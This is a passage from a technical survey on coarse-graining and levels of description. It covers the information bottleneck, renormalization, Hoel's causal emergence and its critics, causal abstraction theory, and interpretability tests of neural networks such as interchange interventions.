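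They trained neural networks to find H from samples of a system, without giving them its equations. For two-dimensional Ising spins in blocks of four, the trained network weighted all four spins equally, which gives Kadanoff's original block variable. By repeating the procedure, they located the critical temperature to within 1 per cent. Their harder test was the dimer model, in which links cover a grid so that every point belongs to exactly one link. The method recovered the model's large-scale variables, even though these behave like electric fields and look nothing like individual links.

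Koch-Janusz and Ringel also added pairs of spins that were strongly coupled to each other but to nothing else. Although these pairs formed a conspicuous regular pattern, the trained network gave them zero weight. A standard network of the same type, trained to reproduce the dimer data, learned quite different features. Learning to reproduce observations therefore does not necessarily select the variables that matter at a distance.

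*Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues, 2018) supports the criterion by proving that if H keeps all of the block's information about the environment, coarse-graining does not lengthen the range of the interactions. A single binary variable often can't hold that much information, so in practice the modeller looks for the H that keeps the most. No fixed rule for coarse-graining suits every system. In the one-dimensional chain, keeping one spin of each pair retains more information than taking a majority vote. On a square grid, keeping a fraction of the spins immediately creates long-range interactions, and the majority vote works better.

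The criterion is closely related to the information bottleneck, a general method of compression. It looks for a summary H of the data V that minimises

I(V; H) − β I(H; E)

The first term penalizes the information the summary keeps, and the second rewards information about a chosen variable E. The number β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory* (Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) shows that the method of Koch-Janusz and Ringel is the limit of very large β with a fixed number of values for H.

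The Ising chain with K = 1 shows how β works. Let V be one spin and let E begin four places to its right. The correlation between V and the nearest spin in E is 0.34, and each bit that H keeps about V can yield at most 0.34² ≈ 0.11 bits about E. The best summary is therefore empty until β exceeds about 9, or 78 if E begins eight places away.

Gordon and colleagues find the same pattern in a large class of physical systems with short-range interactions. As β rises, the optimal summary stays empty up to a threshold and then starts to track one feature. When the buffer is large, that feature is the most relevant quantity in the renormalization group's sense, such as the magnetisation for the two-dimensional Ising model at its critical point. So two separately developed definitions of relevance agree, at least for these systems.

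Placing E far away is a choice about what matters, and the bottleneck itself doesn't require it. If V is a process's past, E is its future and β is very large, the best summary is the causal state. Kline and Palmer (2021), in *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group*, suggest that E could represent a biological function, so that what counts as "large-scale" would depend on that function rather than on length. They prove the connection between the bottleneck and renormalization only for Gaussian variables.

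### Fast variables and memory

A similar argument applies to time. Each air molecule collides with others billions of times a second, while a room's temperature changes over minutes. A model with a one-second time step can replace the collisions with their average effect, because that average settles long before the temperature changes noticeably. A natural time step is therefore one that falls between the two timescales.

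Without such a gap, the omitted variables leave a memory behind. Suppose a room's air temperature A and wall temperature W, both measured relative to the outdoors, follow

dA/dt = −cA − a(A − W) and dW/dt = b(A − W)

where c is the rate of loss through the window and a and b are the rates at which air and walls respond to each other. Solving the second equation for W and substituting it into the first gives

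dA/dt = −(a + c)A(t) + ab ∫₀ᵗ exp(−bs) A(t − s) ds + a exp(−bt) W(0)

A weighted average of past air temperatures has replaced the wall temperature, except for its starting value. The weights fade over a time of about 1/b. If the walls are thin and respond within seconds, the average is practically the current air temperature and the model needs no memory. If the walls are thick concrete, the modeller can treat their temperature as given, as Chanfreut and colleagues did. For walls between these extremes, the model needs either the history of A or the variable W.

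Hazime Mori and Robert Zwanzig showed that this structure is general. When a modeller eliminates variables from a system, the remaining ones follow an equation with three terms: one for their present values, one for their past values (the memory term) and one for the unknown starting state of the eliminated variables. This equation is exact, so it is no simpler than the full model. The modeller simplifies it by cutting the memory short and treating the last term as noise, which works well when the eliminated variables change quickly. In turbulent air, eddies of many sizes change at many different speeds, so there is no clear division between fast variables to eliminate and slow ones to keep.

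### Small everywhere or small in one place

These methods suit systems in which many similar parts interact locally and the quantities of interest are averages. They can detect even very small influences. A field too weak to notice on any one spin is relevant in a cold chain, because it pushes every spin the same way and doubles at each step.

The mutual-information criterion can drop a small local detail even when it matters. A fault light on a boiler might come on in one reading in a million and always mean that a fire will follow. Its entropy is only about 0.00002 bits, so its mutual information with any other variable can't be higher than that. A variable that matches a distant coin toss 50.5 per cent of the time shares about 0.00007 bits with the toss. If there is room for only one of them, the criterion keeps the useless coin-toss variable and drops the fire warning. Weighting the fire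 more heavily would fix this, but someone who cares about fires has to supply the weight.

Irrelevant quantities occasionally matter in physics as well. In an Ising model with more than four dimensions, the interaction that limits the magnetisation shrinks at every coarse-graining step near the critical point, but setting it to zero would make the predicted magnetisation infinite. Physicists call such a quantity dangerously irrelevant.

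### Applying the idea to learned models

*Data coarse graining can improve model performance* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2025) gives some support for discarding weak variables before learning. It analyses linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. With 900 features, 1,200 examples, a signal with four times the variance of the noise, and true weights spread evenly between −1 and 1, the paper's formula gives an expected error of three times the noise variance. Discarding the half of the features with the weakest signal lowers the error to 1.4 times the noise variance, while discarding the strongest half raises it to 6.2 times. The weak features contain information, but estimating their weights from so few examples adds more error than they remove. Discarding them also helps when the regression uses the best possible penalty on large weights,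 but the benefit depends on knowing in advance which features are weak.

The theory is at an earlier stage for deep networks. Peraza Coppola and Helias (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, study how error falls with more data in a class of weakly non-linear networks. They can sort changes to the model into relevant and irrelevant, and they find a form of universality when the dataset is large. But they had to give each quantity a range of growth rates instead of the single rate physicists assign, partly because the data have no equivalent of a uniform space.

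*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using renormalization to decide which details of a trained network an analyst can safely ignore. It points to sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into separate features. As the number of features increases, a feature for "scientist" may split into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer, much as a finer grain separates states that a coarser one merges. The paper is a research agenda and does not claim that networks are renormalizable in the strict physical sense.

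The main obstacle is that a network has no obvious equivalent of distance. In a language model, two things might be close because they are adjacent in the text, because they have related meanings, or because the network represents them similarly. Greenspan and colleagues expect that researchers will have to discover the right scale, which may be a combination of several. If researchers choose one that doesn't match how the network's parts interact, the coarse description could have long-range interactions throughout and be no easier to understand than the network.

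## The view that the best level is where causes are strongest

A full description of the molecules in a room would be enough to predict that its thermostat reads 20 degrees. But the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues in *Quantifying emergent complexity* (2026) that it would be a poor explanation of the reading, because countless other arrangements of molecules would have had the same effect. The room's temperature is a better explanation, since at any other temperature the thermostat would have read something else. Hoel has argued since 2013 that causes can be stronger at a coarse level than at the finest one, which he calls causal emergence. On this view, a modeller should look for the level where causes determine their effects most reliably and different causes have different effects.

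### Effective information

The first version of the theory measures causal strength by intervention. In the procedure that Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, describes, an experimenter sets a system to each of its n states equally often and records the state that follows. Effective information (EI) is the mutual information between the two:

EI = H[next state] − H[next state | state set]

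It splits into two parts and a size term:

- determinism = 1 − H[next state | state set] / log₂ n
- degeneracy = 1 − H[next state] / log₂ n
- EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n

Determinism is 1 if every state has only one possible successor, and 0 if every state leads to all n states with equal probability. Degeneracy is 1 if all states lead to the same successor, and 0 if every state occurs equally often as a successor over the whole experiment. Hoel defines effectiveness as determinism minus degeneracy. A switch that turns a lamp on or off and a dial that sets a lamp to one of 256 brightnesses both have an effectiveness of 1, but the switch has an EI of 1 bit and the dial has an EI of 8 bits.

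Hoel's standard example has eight states, like the positions of a marble in a tray with eight compartments. Each shake moves a marble in any of the first seven compartments to one of those seven at random, while a marble in the eighth stays there. Averaged over all eight starting positions, the marble is equally likely to end up in any compartment, so degeneracy is 0. But seven of the starting positions leave log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits of uncertainty about the next position. The average uncertainty over all eight is 2.46 bits out of a possible 3, which gives a determinism of 0.18 and an EI of 0.54 bits.

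We can now group the seven connected compartments into one macrostate, "open", and call the eighth "closed". Each macrostate always leads to itself, so determinism is 1, degeneracy is still 0 and EI is 1 bit. The size term falls from 3 bits to 1, but effectiveness rises more than fivefold.

Grouping can also raise EI when there is no noise. If the tray is tilted so that a marble in any of the seven connected compartments rolls into the first, determinism is 1 but degeneracy is 0.82. EI is again 0.54 bits, and the same grouping raises it to 1 bit.

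### Macrostates as an error-correcting code

Hoel compares this to sending messages over a noisy channel. The sender cannot remove the noise but can choose which inputs to use, and can treat inputs the receiver would confuse as a single symbol. The channel's capacity is the most mutual information any choice of input probabilities can achieve. In the analogy, the transition probabilities are the channel, the interventions are the inputs, and a macrostate is a code word.

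An intervention on a macrostate is an average over interventions on its members. Setting the marble to "open" means putting it in each of the seven compartments with probability 1/7. For the shaken tray, the channel's capacity is exactly 1 bit, which the two-state model reaches. An experimenter who uses all eight compartments equally gets less than 1 bit because seven eighths of the trials start from positions that all lead to the same distribution of outcomes.

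Larger groups do not always score higher. Chen (2025), in *A Law of Emergence*, simulated a two-dimensional Ising model and found that the EI of a block rose from 0.03 bits for a single spin to 1.46 bits for blocks 16 spins wide, then fell to 1.08 bits for blocks 32 spins wide. Averaging removes noise, but influences travel only a short distance in one time step, so a very large block cannot respond as a whole. Part of the rise may occur only because a larger block has more possible values.

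### Causal Emergence 2.0

In *Now published*, Hoel concedes that the original mathematics had flaws, particularly in EI. The original theory also selected only one level, although a computer has useful descriptions at the level of its circuits, machine code and operating system. The revised theory appeared in 2025 as *Causal Emergence 2.0* and in a journal in January 2026.

It starts from two properties of a cause c and its effect e:

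- sufficiency = P(e | c)
- necessity = 1 − P(e | c does not occur), which is 1 when no other cause could produce e

Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, examined more than a dozen measures of causal strength from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields, and found that nearly all combine some version of these two. Determinism generalises sufficiency. Specificity, defined as 1 − degeneracy, generalises necessity. Hoel adds them to get a score for each level, called CP for "causal primitives":

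CP = determinism + specificity − 1

This is the old effectiveness under a new name. The size term has gone.

The theory then merges states step by step along a path from the microstates to a coarse description. The system's causal emergence is the sum of the rises in CP from these steps. Hoel discards groupings that misrepresent the dynamics. *Causal Emergence 2.0* tests a grouping by starting a random walker in every microstate and comparing its movements at the fine and coarse levels for five time steps, and rejects the grouping if they differ at all. Any grouping that passes is strongly lumpable.

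In Hoel's main example, four of eight states each have a certain and separate successor, while the other four lead to one another at random. Merging the four noisy states one at a time gives:

| Noisy states merged | States left | CP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0.67 | |
| Two | 7 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Three | 6 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| Four | 5 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

The total gain is 0.33, and further merging adds nothing. Emergent complexity measures how evenly the gains are spread. If pᵢ is step i's share of the total gain, then

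emergent complexity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For the three gains in the table this is 1.57 bits, close to the maximum of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58.

Hoel also compares two systems that each have two groups of four states. In the first, the members of a group are interchangeable, most of the gain comes from the last merger, and the emergent complexity is 1.67 bits. In the second, one member of each group behaves differently from the other three. This spreads the gains more evenly, and the emergent complexity is 2.56 bits (2.07 in the preprint). The total gain is 0.27 in the first system but only 0.13 in the second, so a system can have more emergent complexity while showing less emergence.

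### Building systems with a chosen scale

A single path leaves out most of the 4,140 possible groupings of eight states. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) score every grouping and credit it only with the CP it adds over the best finer grouping beneath it. One of their systems has a starting state, a two-state cycle and two end states. Only five of its 52 groupings earn any credit, and the division into start, cycle and end earns the most.

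Jansma and Hoel can also design a system in which only one coarse grouping raises the CP. They use cycles, because merging only some of a cycle's states doesn't simplify it. Suppose three states form a cycle, in which the system moves to the next state with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays where it is, and there are four other states that the system never leaves. The full description has a CP of 0.89. Merging two of the three cycling states lowers it to 0.88, because it is then less certain whether the next step will leave the pair, but merging all three raises it to 1. A designer can choose the level at which the gain appears by changing the number and size of the cycles.

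Jansma and Hoel also grew networks of 40 states in which new states tended to attach to well-connected ones. Emergent complexity peaked when this preference was near the strength that produces a scale-free network, where a few nodes have very many links. With a stronger preference, the gains moved towards the coarsest levels. In all these cases, they knew the transition probabilities exactly. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* addresses the harder task of finding macroscopic dynamics in raw observations.

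### Does the gain come from the choice of experiment?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised the best-known objection in 2017. Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, argues that the first version of the theory gets its result by changing the experiment. Choosing among the eight compartments equally often puts the marble in the open area seven times in eight. Choosing equally between "open" and "closed" puts it there only half the time. If both models face the same experiment, the coarse one has no advantage:

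| How the experimenter places the marble | EI formula, eight compartments | EI formula, two macrostates |
|---|---|---|
| Each compartment equally often | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Each macrostate equally often | 1 bit | 1 bit |

This is an instance of the data processing inequality. Anyone who knows the compartment can work out the macrostate, so the macrostate cannot carry more information about what happens next than the compartment does.

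Hoel's defence is that each level should have its own randomised trial. Jansma and Hoel note that nobody testing a light switch counts its atoms to decide how often to try "up" and "down". Comolatti and Hoel argue that using naturally occurring frequencies would also be a mistake, because a system that has settled into one state would then have no causes. They accept that overall EI shows no emergence under those frequencies, but they find emergence in individual transitions and with other measures. They also admit that a uniform distribution can give absurd results. If a friend forgets to water a plant, for example, it gives the same weight to the possibility of the Queen of England watering it as to that of the friend watering it.

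The defence justifies each trial separately, but not treating the difference between their results as extra causation. The 2025 version is easier to defend because it can show a gain without changing the experiment. Hoel gives the example of two separate groups of four states each, with random movement inside each group. Setting each state equally often also sets each group equally often. EI is 1 bit at both levels, so there is no emergence under the original theory, but CP rises from 0.33 for the states to 1 for the groups.

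That meets Aaronson's objection as he stated it, but the information has not increased. CP here divides the same 1 bit by log₂ 8 = 3 at the fine level and by log₂ 2 = 1 at the coarse level. By the data processing inequality, any rise in this version of CP under matching distributions must come from the smaller divisor. CP here is the share of a state's description that affects what follows. For a Markov process with equally likely states, it is the same ratio as Shalizi and Moore's predictive efficiency. A higher ratio is a good reason to prefer a compact description, but it is not evidence of additional causal power.

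Without the size term, the switch and the 256-level dial also get the same score. Hoel suggests choosing the finest level that reaches the highest CP, or putting the size term back when a modeller needs a single level.

Hoel still recommends a uniform distribution at each level, and the size of the gain depends on that choice. For the shaken tray, CP rises from 0.18 to 1 under that rule, but only to 0.54 if the experimenter keeps choosing the eight compartments equally often. The result also depends on how the modeller lists the states. For a world model with continuous variables, testing a fan at equal steps of speed is a different experiment from testing it at equal steps of power.

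### Interventions with more than one meaning

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object to averaging over the different ways a macro-intervention could be carried out. Their example is total cholesterol, which combines two forms, HDL and LDL, with opposing effects. Raising total cholesterol could mean raising either or both, so its effect is ambiguous. One can average over the possibilities, but the choice of average is arbitrary.

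One reviewer of Eberhardt and Lee replied that merging opposing effects should lower the causal score. It often does, but an ambiguous grouping can still have the highest score, as a small change to the tray shows. Suppose a one-way flap connects the seventh compartment to the eighth. On each shake, a marble in the seventh drops into the eighth half the time and otherwise lands at random in one of the first six. Setting the marble to "open" now gives it a 7 per cent chance of being in the eighth compartment after one shake. But no actual starting position gives that chance, since it is 50 per cent from the seventh compartment and zero from the other six.

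The ambiguous grouping has an EI of 0.81 bits, compared with 0.58 for the full description. Grouping only the first six compartments and keeping the seventh separate would remove the ambiguity but lower the EI to 0.70 bits.

Eberhardt and Lee also show that marginalising (leaving out intermediate time steps) and abstracting (grouping states) do not commute. If the compartments are grouped first and the model then calculates two shakes ahead, a marble starting in "open" has a 13.8 per cent chance of reaching the eighth compartment. Calculating two shakes ahead first and then grouping gives 13.3 per cent. The figures differ because a marble still in the open area after one shake is slightly less likely to be in the seventh compartment than it was at the start, and the grouped model leaves out this change.

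Hoel's consistency test deals with both problems. The ambiguous grouping fails the test because a marble in the seventh compartment behaves differently from one in the first, and the version that keeps the seventh separate passes. When a grouping is strongly lumpable, every way of setting a macrostate has the same effect on later macrostates, and the order of the two operations makes no difference.

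However, this protection comes from the lumpability test rather than the causal score. Jansma and Hoel drop the test, saying that it made no significant difference to their results, but do not show the data. The test matters a great deal for the tray with the flap, because without it the ambiguous grouping has the higher CP, 0.81 against 0.44. Keeping the test also has a drawback, since it rejects groupings that are only approximately lumpable, as most groupings of a real system will be.

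### In the system or in the description?

The philosopher Joe Dewhurst doubts that the theory identifies any new causes. In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (2020), he points out that any intervention on a macrostate is also an intervention on a microstate. An experimenter cannot put the marble in the open area without putting it in a particular compartment, and the same physical process follows under either description. The theory therefore shows that a coarse description can explain more, but not that the coarse level has causal powers of its own.

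Dewhurst still thinks that Hoel has found something useful. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "real patterns" for regularities that a coarse description tracks better than a fine one. The system determines which descriptions do this, even if people's interests affect which ones they look for. Dewhurst allows that if causation is nothing more than such patterns, causal emergence would be real in a weak sense. Aaronson similarly holds that a reductionist can agree that somebody scratched their nose because it itched.

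In the 2025 version, coarse levels add to the causal workings of the finest level rather than override them. This avoids the original theory's odd implication that a coarse level could leave the microstates with no causal role. Hoel maintains that the gains in CP are irreducible by definition even when the levels are reducible. But defining them that way doesn't answer Dewhurst's question of whether a higher score corresponds to anything more than a better description.

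Hoel also accepts that the gain disappears if each microstate leads with certainty to a different successor, but he replies that few scientific models are like this. Removing all uncertainty, he adds, might require a model of the whole universe, which would leave nobody outside it to intervene. Yet much of the noise in an ordinary model comes from what the modeller left out. The marble's movements, for example, are random only because the model omits the hand that shakes the tray. A high score for a coarse level may therefore reflect gaps in the fine model as much as the causal structure of the system.

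## The view that a coarse model must give right answers under intervention

Total cholesterol, Eberhardt and Lee's example of an ambiguous variable, is the sum of LDL, which raises the rate of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. Suppose each unit of LDL adds two points to a risk score and each unit of HDL subtracts three. Raising the total by 20 units then adds 40 points if the increase is all LDL, subtracts 60 if it is all HDL, and leaves the score unchanged if it is 12 units of LDL and 8 of HDL. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, use the same example of a coarse variable that has no single effect.

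Total cholesterol might forecast heart disease quite well in a population where the two kinds of cholesterol keep a steady ratio. The forecast would fail once a drug changed only one of them. Causal abstraction is a theory of how to avoid such failures. Under this theory, a coarse model is acceptable only if it correctly predicts the effects of interventions. Closure, by contrast, concerns how well a macroscopic variable predicts its own future.

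### Two routes to one answer

The theory compares a detailed causal model with a coarse one. Each model comes with a list of allowed interventions, which are the ones that somebody can carry out or cares about. A map τ turns each detailed state into a coarse state, and a second map ω turns each detailed intervention into a coarse one. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, start from a definition that Rubenstein and colleagues proposed in 2017 under the name "exact transformation". It requires, for every allowed intervention i,

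τ(P_detailed(state | do(i))) = P_coarse(state | do(ω(i)))

Intervening in the detailed model and then coarse-graining the result must give the same probabilities as coarse-graining the intervention and carrying it out in the coarse model. Israeli and Goldenfeld's test for cellular automata has the same form, but it compares how the two levels change over time instead of how they respond to interventions.

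Beckers and Halpern illustrate the definition with an election. A campaign can run one, both or neither of two advertisements, and 99 people then vote. The detailed model has a variable for every vote. The coarse model has only the advertisements, the winner, and the vote totals of three groups of 33 people whose members respond to the advertisements in the same way. If one can intervene only on the advertisements, the coarse model satisfies the definition.

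In linear systems, a model of averages also gives right answers under intervention if every cause has the same summed effect. Suppose a hall has two heaters and two zones. Each kilowatt from the first heater warms zone A by 3 degrees and zone B by 1, and each kilowatt from the second warms zone A by 1 and zone B by 3. An extra kilowatt from either heater raises the average temperature by 2 degrees, so a model with only average power and average temperature is right whichever heater someone turns up. If the second heater instead stands by an open window and warms each zone by only 1 degree, an extra kilowatt from it raises the average by 1 degree rather than 2, and the model fails. Averaging the two kinds of cholesterol fails for the same reason, since their effects are plus two and minus three.

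### What each stricter definition rules out

Beckers and Halpern argue that exact transformation is too permissive. If any two models allow no interventions and each has only one possible set of background conditions, each produces a single state. A map that sends everything in the first model to the single state of the second then satisfies the equation, and so does a similar map in the other direction. This means that a model of a boiler could count as an abstraction of a model of an election. To exclude such cases, they define a *uniform transformation*, which must work for every probability distribution over the detailed model's background conditions.

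A free choice of ω leaves another loophole. Imagine two lamps. In one model, the second lamp copies the first, and the only allowed interventions set the first lamp. In the other model, the lamps are independent, and the only allowed interventions set both lamps to the same value. The outcomes always match, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other, although only one contains a causal link between the lamps.

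In what Beckers and Halpern call an *abstraction*, τ therefore determines ω. A detailed intervention corresponds to a coarse one only if the states it leaves possible map onto exactly the states that the coarse intervention leaves possible. In the election, fixing all 33 votes in a group corresponds to fixing the group's total. Fixing one vote at "yes" leaves the total anywhere from 1 to 33, so it has no coarse counterpart. Every coarse state must also correspond to at least one detailed state. This rules out adding a switch to the coarse model that has no basis in the detailed one and would make everything behave arbitrarily if it were off.

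The modeller can still choose a convenient list of interventions. A *strong abstraction* removes that freedom: every coarse intervention must have a detailed counterpart, and the two routes must agree for every detailed intervention that has a coarse one. Two of Beckers and Halpern's examples fail for different reasons:

- The detailed model of a moving object has its mass, speed and height, and the coarse model has its kinetic and potential energy. Someone who fixes only the mass leaves every combination of energies possible, so at the coarse level this counts as doing nothing. Yet doubling the mass doubles both energies. The coarse model is a valid abstraction only if the list leaves out interventions on mass alone.
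- A picture has 100 by 100 black or white pixels, and the coarse variables count the black pixels in its upper half and in its left half. The halves share a quarter of the picture, so the counts can never differ by more than 2,500. Nobody can set one count without restricting the other, and an intervention on a single count has no detailed counterpart.

The strictest definition, *constructive abstraction*, adds that each coarse variable must have a separate set of detailed variables, with any left over ignored by the coarse model. This rules out cases where one detailed variable helps determine two coarse ones, as mass does with both energies. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful definition in practice. They also conjecture that strong abstractions are always constructive, perhaps given some minor technical conditions. If so, this added requirement would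 make little difference.

### Measuring how wrong a coarse model is

Few coarse models of real systems satisfy the equation exactly, so researchers also measure the gap between its two sides. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, write the error for one pair of matching interventions as

error = D(coarse model's prediction, coarse-grained result of the detailed model)

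where D is a squared difference for definite outcomes, or a distance between distributions for random ones.

A model's overall error then depends on how we combine its errors across interventions. Zennaro and colleagues take the worst case, while Kekić and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues take an average. The two can give very different results. If a model of a heated hall is right for 999 interventions and 5 degrees out for the thousandth, its worst-case error is 5 degrees but its average error is 0.005 degrees. The average also depends on how often each intervention occurs, so it has the same problem as effective information, which is that somebody has to choose that distribution. Using the worst case avoids this problem, but it can lead us to reject a model because of an intervention that nobody will ever make.

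Méloux and colleagues prove that when modellers stack one abstraction on another, the average error of the whole stack is at most the sum of the average errors at each step, provided the distributions of interventions at the different levels are compatible. They measure error by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a model of zones has an average error of 0.02 relative to the molecules, and a model of the whole building has an average error of 0.03 relative to the zones, the building model's average error relative to the molecules is at most 0.05.

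### One coarse intervention, several effects

Some coarse variables fail because a single coarse intervention can be carried out in several detailed ways that have different effects. Most definitions of abstraction exclude these variables through what Xia and Bareinboim call the abstract invariance condition, which allows two detailed values to share a coarse value only if they have the same effects on later variables. Xia and Bareinboim doubt that modellers can usually rely on this condition. The true detailed model is rarely available to check, and any method that compresses data breaks the condition if something it discards affects a later variable.

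Their main example has two insurance companies with equal numbers of customers. Each sells two cheap plans and an expensive one:

| | Plan 1 (cheap) | Plan 2 (cheap) | Plan 3 (expensive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a claim succeeds | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Share of company A's customers | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Share of company B's customers | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

An analyst who records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive cannot predict the effect of giving someone a cheap plan, because the chance of a successful claim could be 0.9 or 0.1.

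Merging plans 1 and 3 also breaks the condition, even though both have a success rate of 0.9, because the condition must hold for each individual case as well as on average. In this model, separate chance factors determine whether a claim would succeed under each plan, so a particular claim might succeed under plan 1 and fail under plan 3. The merged variable predicts success rates correctly under intervention, but it doesn't determine whether a given customer's claim would have succeeded on the other plan. In earlier work by Xia and Bareinboim, a coarse model can be valid for interventions without being valid for such counterfactual questions.

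For plans 1 and 2, where even the success rates differ, they use the *projected abstraction*, which treats a coarse intervention as a random choice among its detailed versions. The coarse model records whether a plan is cheap or expensive, but not which cheap plan the customer has. That missing detail is treated as one of the unobserved factors that affect whether a claim succeeds.

Suppose each company keeps its usual mix of cheap plans. Four fifths of company A's cheap customers have plan 1, so a claim on a cheap plan from A succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The probability is 0.26 for company B and 0.5 over both companies. The coarse model therefore needs a direct arrow from company to claim. In the detailed model, the company affected claims only through the plan, but the coarse model records only that the plan is cheap, and which cheap plan a customer has depends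 on the company.

This gives ambiguous interventions a consistent meaning, and it takes the average from the system, which partly answers Eberhardt and Lee's complaint that any average is arbitrary. But it also makes the effect of a coarse variable depend on the current mix. If company B replaced plan 2 with plan 1, the success rate of its cheap plans would rise from 0.26 to 0.9, although neither plan had changed. An estimate of total cholesterol's effect would have the same weakness, because it would average over the ways total cholesterol varies in the population studied, and a new drug might change it quite differently.

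Whether an intervention is ambiguous can also depend on the model's boundary. In the building that Chanfreut and colleagues describe, "watts into the office" is a valid variable for a model of one office, where it makes no difference whether the heat comes from an opened valve or from hotter water. If the model also contains the neighbouring offices, the variable becomes ambiguous because the two actions affect those offices differently.

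### Any network can match any algorithm

Researchers also use causal abstraction to study what a trained neural network is doing. The network is the detailed model and a simple algorithm is the coarse one. In one test task, a language model reads a short text in which two friends, Juana and Kristi, find a mango. The second sentence says that Kristi gives it away but stops before the recipient's name, which should be "Juana". One possible algorithm uses a single internal variable to record whether the person acting in the second sentence was named first or second, then picks the other person.

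To test this, a researcher runs the network on two texts with different patterns and copies the part of its activity that supposedly holds the variable from one run into the other. If the algorithm is right, the answer should switch to the other name. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's answer matches the one the algorithm would give.

A variable rarely sits in a single neuron. The researcher therefore first applies a reversible map that re-expresses a layer's activity in new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates, and maps the result back. Most studies restrict this map to linear functions, but the definition of causal abstraction contains no such restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without it the test is empty. If a network solves a task, then some map makes it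 match any algorithm that solves the same task. The proof requires that

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- no layer loses information about the input;
- every layer can still lead to every possible answer; and
- the network has room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.

The proof relies on there being only countably many texts, so a layer can reach only countably many states. Each coordinate can take uncountably many real values, so the map can give every reachable state a different number in every coordinate. Any single coordinate is then enough to identify the whole text, and therefore the value of any variable in any algorithm.

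The second step deals with the swaps. Copying one coordinate from another run creates a combination of numbers that ordinary runs do not produce. The map must turn this combination back into a state of the layer, but the network's ordinary behaviour does not determine which one. Uncountably many states lead the rest of the network to each answer, so the map can pick one that gives whatever answer the algorithm requires. The map then works like a lookup table, and the match shows almost nothing about how the network reached its own answers.

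Experiments by Sutter and colleagues went further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. With a flexible non-linear map, randomly initialised models of every size reached 100 per cent interchange-intervention accuracy, although they could not do the task. Strangely, the two smallest models scored lower after full training than before it.

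Restricting the map makes it possible for an algorithm to fail the test. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only at the end of training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's skill. Similarly, in a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps controlled the algorithm's variables much less well in the third layer than in the first. This difference disappeared with non-linear maps.

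But restricting the maps to linear ones assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they don't for some concepts. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so even they may compute part of the algorithm themselves. Researchers who allow every map will find variables that aren't there, but they may miss real ones if they allow only linear maps.

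Testing the map on new cases may be a better safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a map on texts with one set of names and tested it on texts with different names, its accuracy was low, as one would expect of a lookup table. A map that had found a real variable should also work on new names. The same test would be worth running on any world model whose variables a researcher reads through a fitted map.

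### Which measures detect a broken explanation?

Méloux and colleagues tested more than thirty metrics for judging coarse explanations, using ten simulated systems for which the right explanation is already known. These include a gas of particles, explained by the gas laws; individual predators and prey, explained by equations for their populations; and the transistors of the MOS 6502 processor, explained by its instructions. For each system, they also broke the explanation on purpose by changing one of the models, the map between them or the conditions of use. After rescaling, a metric had to give a valid explanation an error of at most 0.10 and a broken one an error of at least 0.15.

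Metrics based on causal abstraction separated the two groups best and applied to every system. Several information-theoretic metrics assigned high errors even to valid explanations. Metrics that compare outputs can't distinguish different mechanisms that produce the same outputs.

Six smaller experiments tested specific faults, each of them invisible in ordinary observations or visible only under certain interventions. No observational, functional or information-theoretic metric detected them consistently. The causal metrics differed among themselves. The causal abstraction error (CAE), which Méloux and colleagues introduce, averages the error over random interventions and also disturbs the variables that the coarse model leaves out. They ran it with and without this last part:

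| Fault in the explanation | Interchange accuracy | CAE, left-out variables untouched | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden food supply affects the prey | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Hidden backup path to the output | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Wrong intermediate value, later cancelled out | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Link between two effects that does not exist | Detected | Detected | Detected |
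| Wrong rule for a state that never occurs naturally | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Missing link from an intermediate variable | Missed | Detected | Detected |

Checking outputs is not enough, because an explanation can produce the right outputs from a wrong intermediate value. In the real system, m = 2x and the output is m + 3. The broken explanation has m = 3x and an output of ⅔m + 3. Both give 2x + 3, and copying m from one run to another changes both outputs by the same amount. But setting m to 6 gives an output of 9 in the system and 7 in the explanation.

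The backup path is harder to find. The coarse model has an input, an intermediate variable m and an output, but leaves out two switches, a and b. In the broken case, the output is on if m is on or if exactly one of the switches is on. Both switches are normally off, so the output follows m, even when someone sets the input or m. No test confined to the coarse model's variables can reveal the fault, but turning on one switch will.

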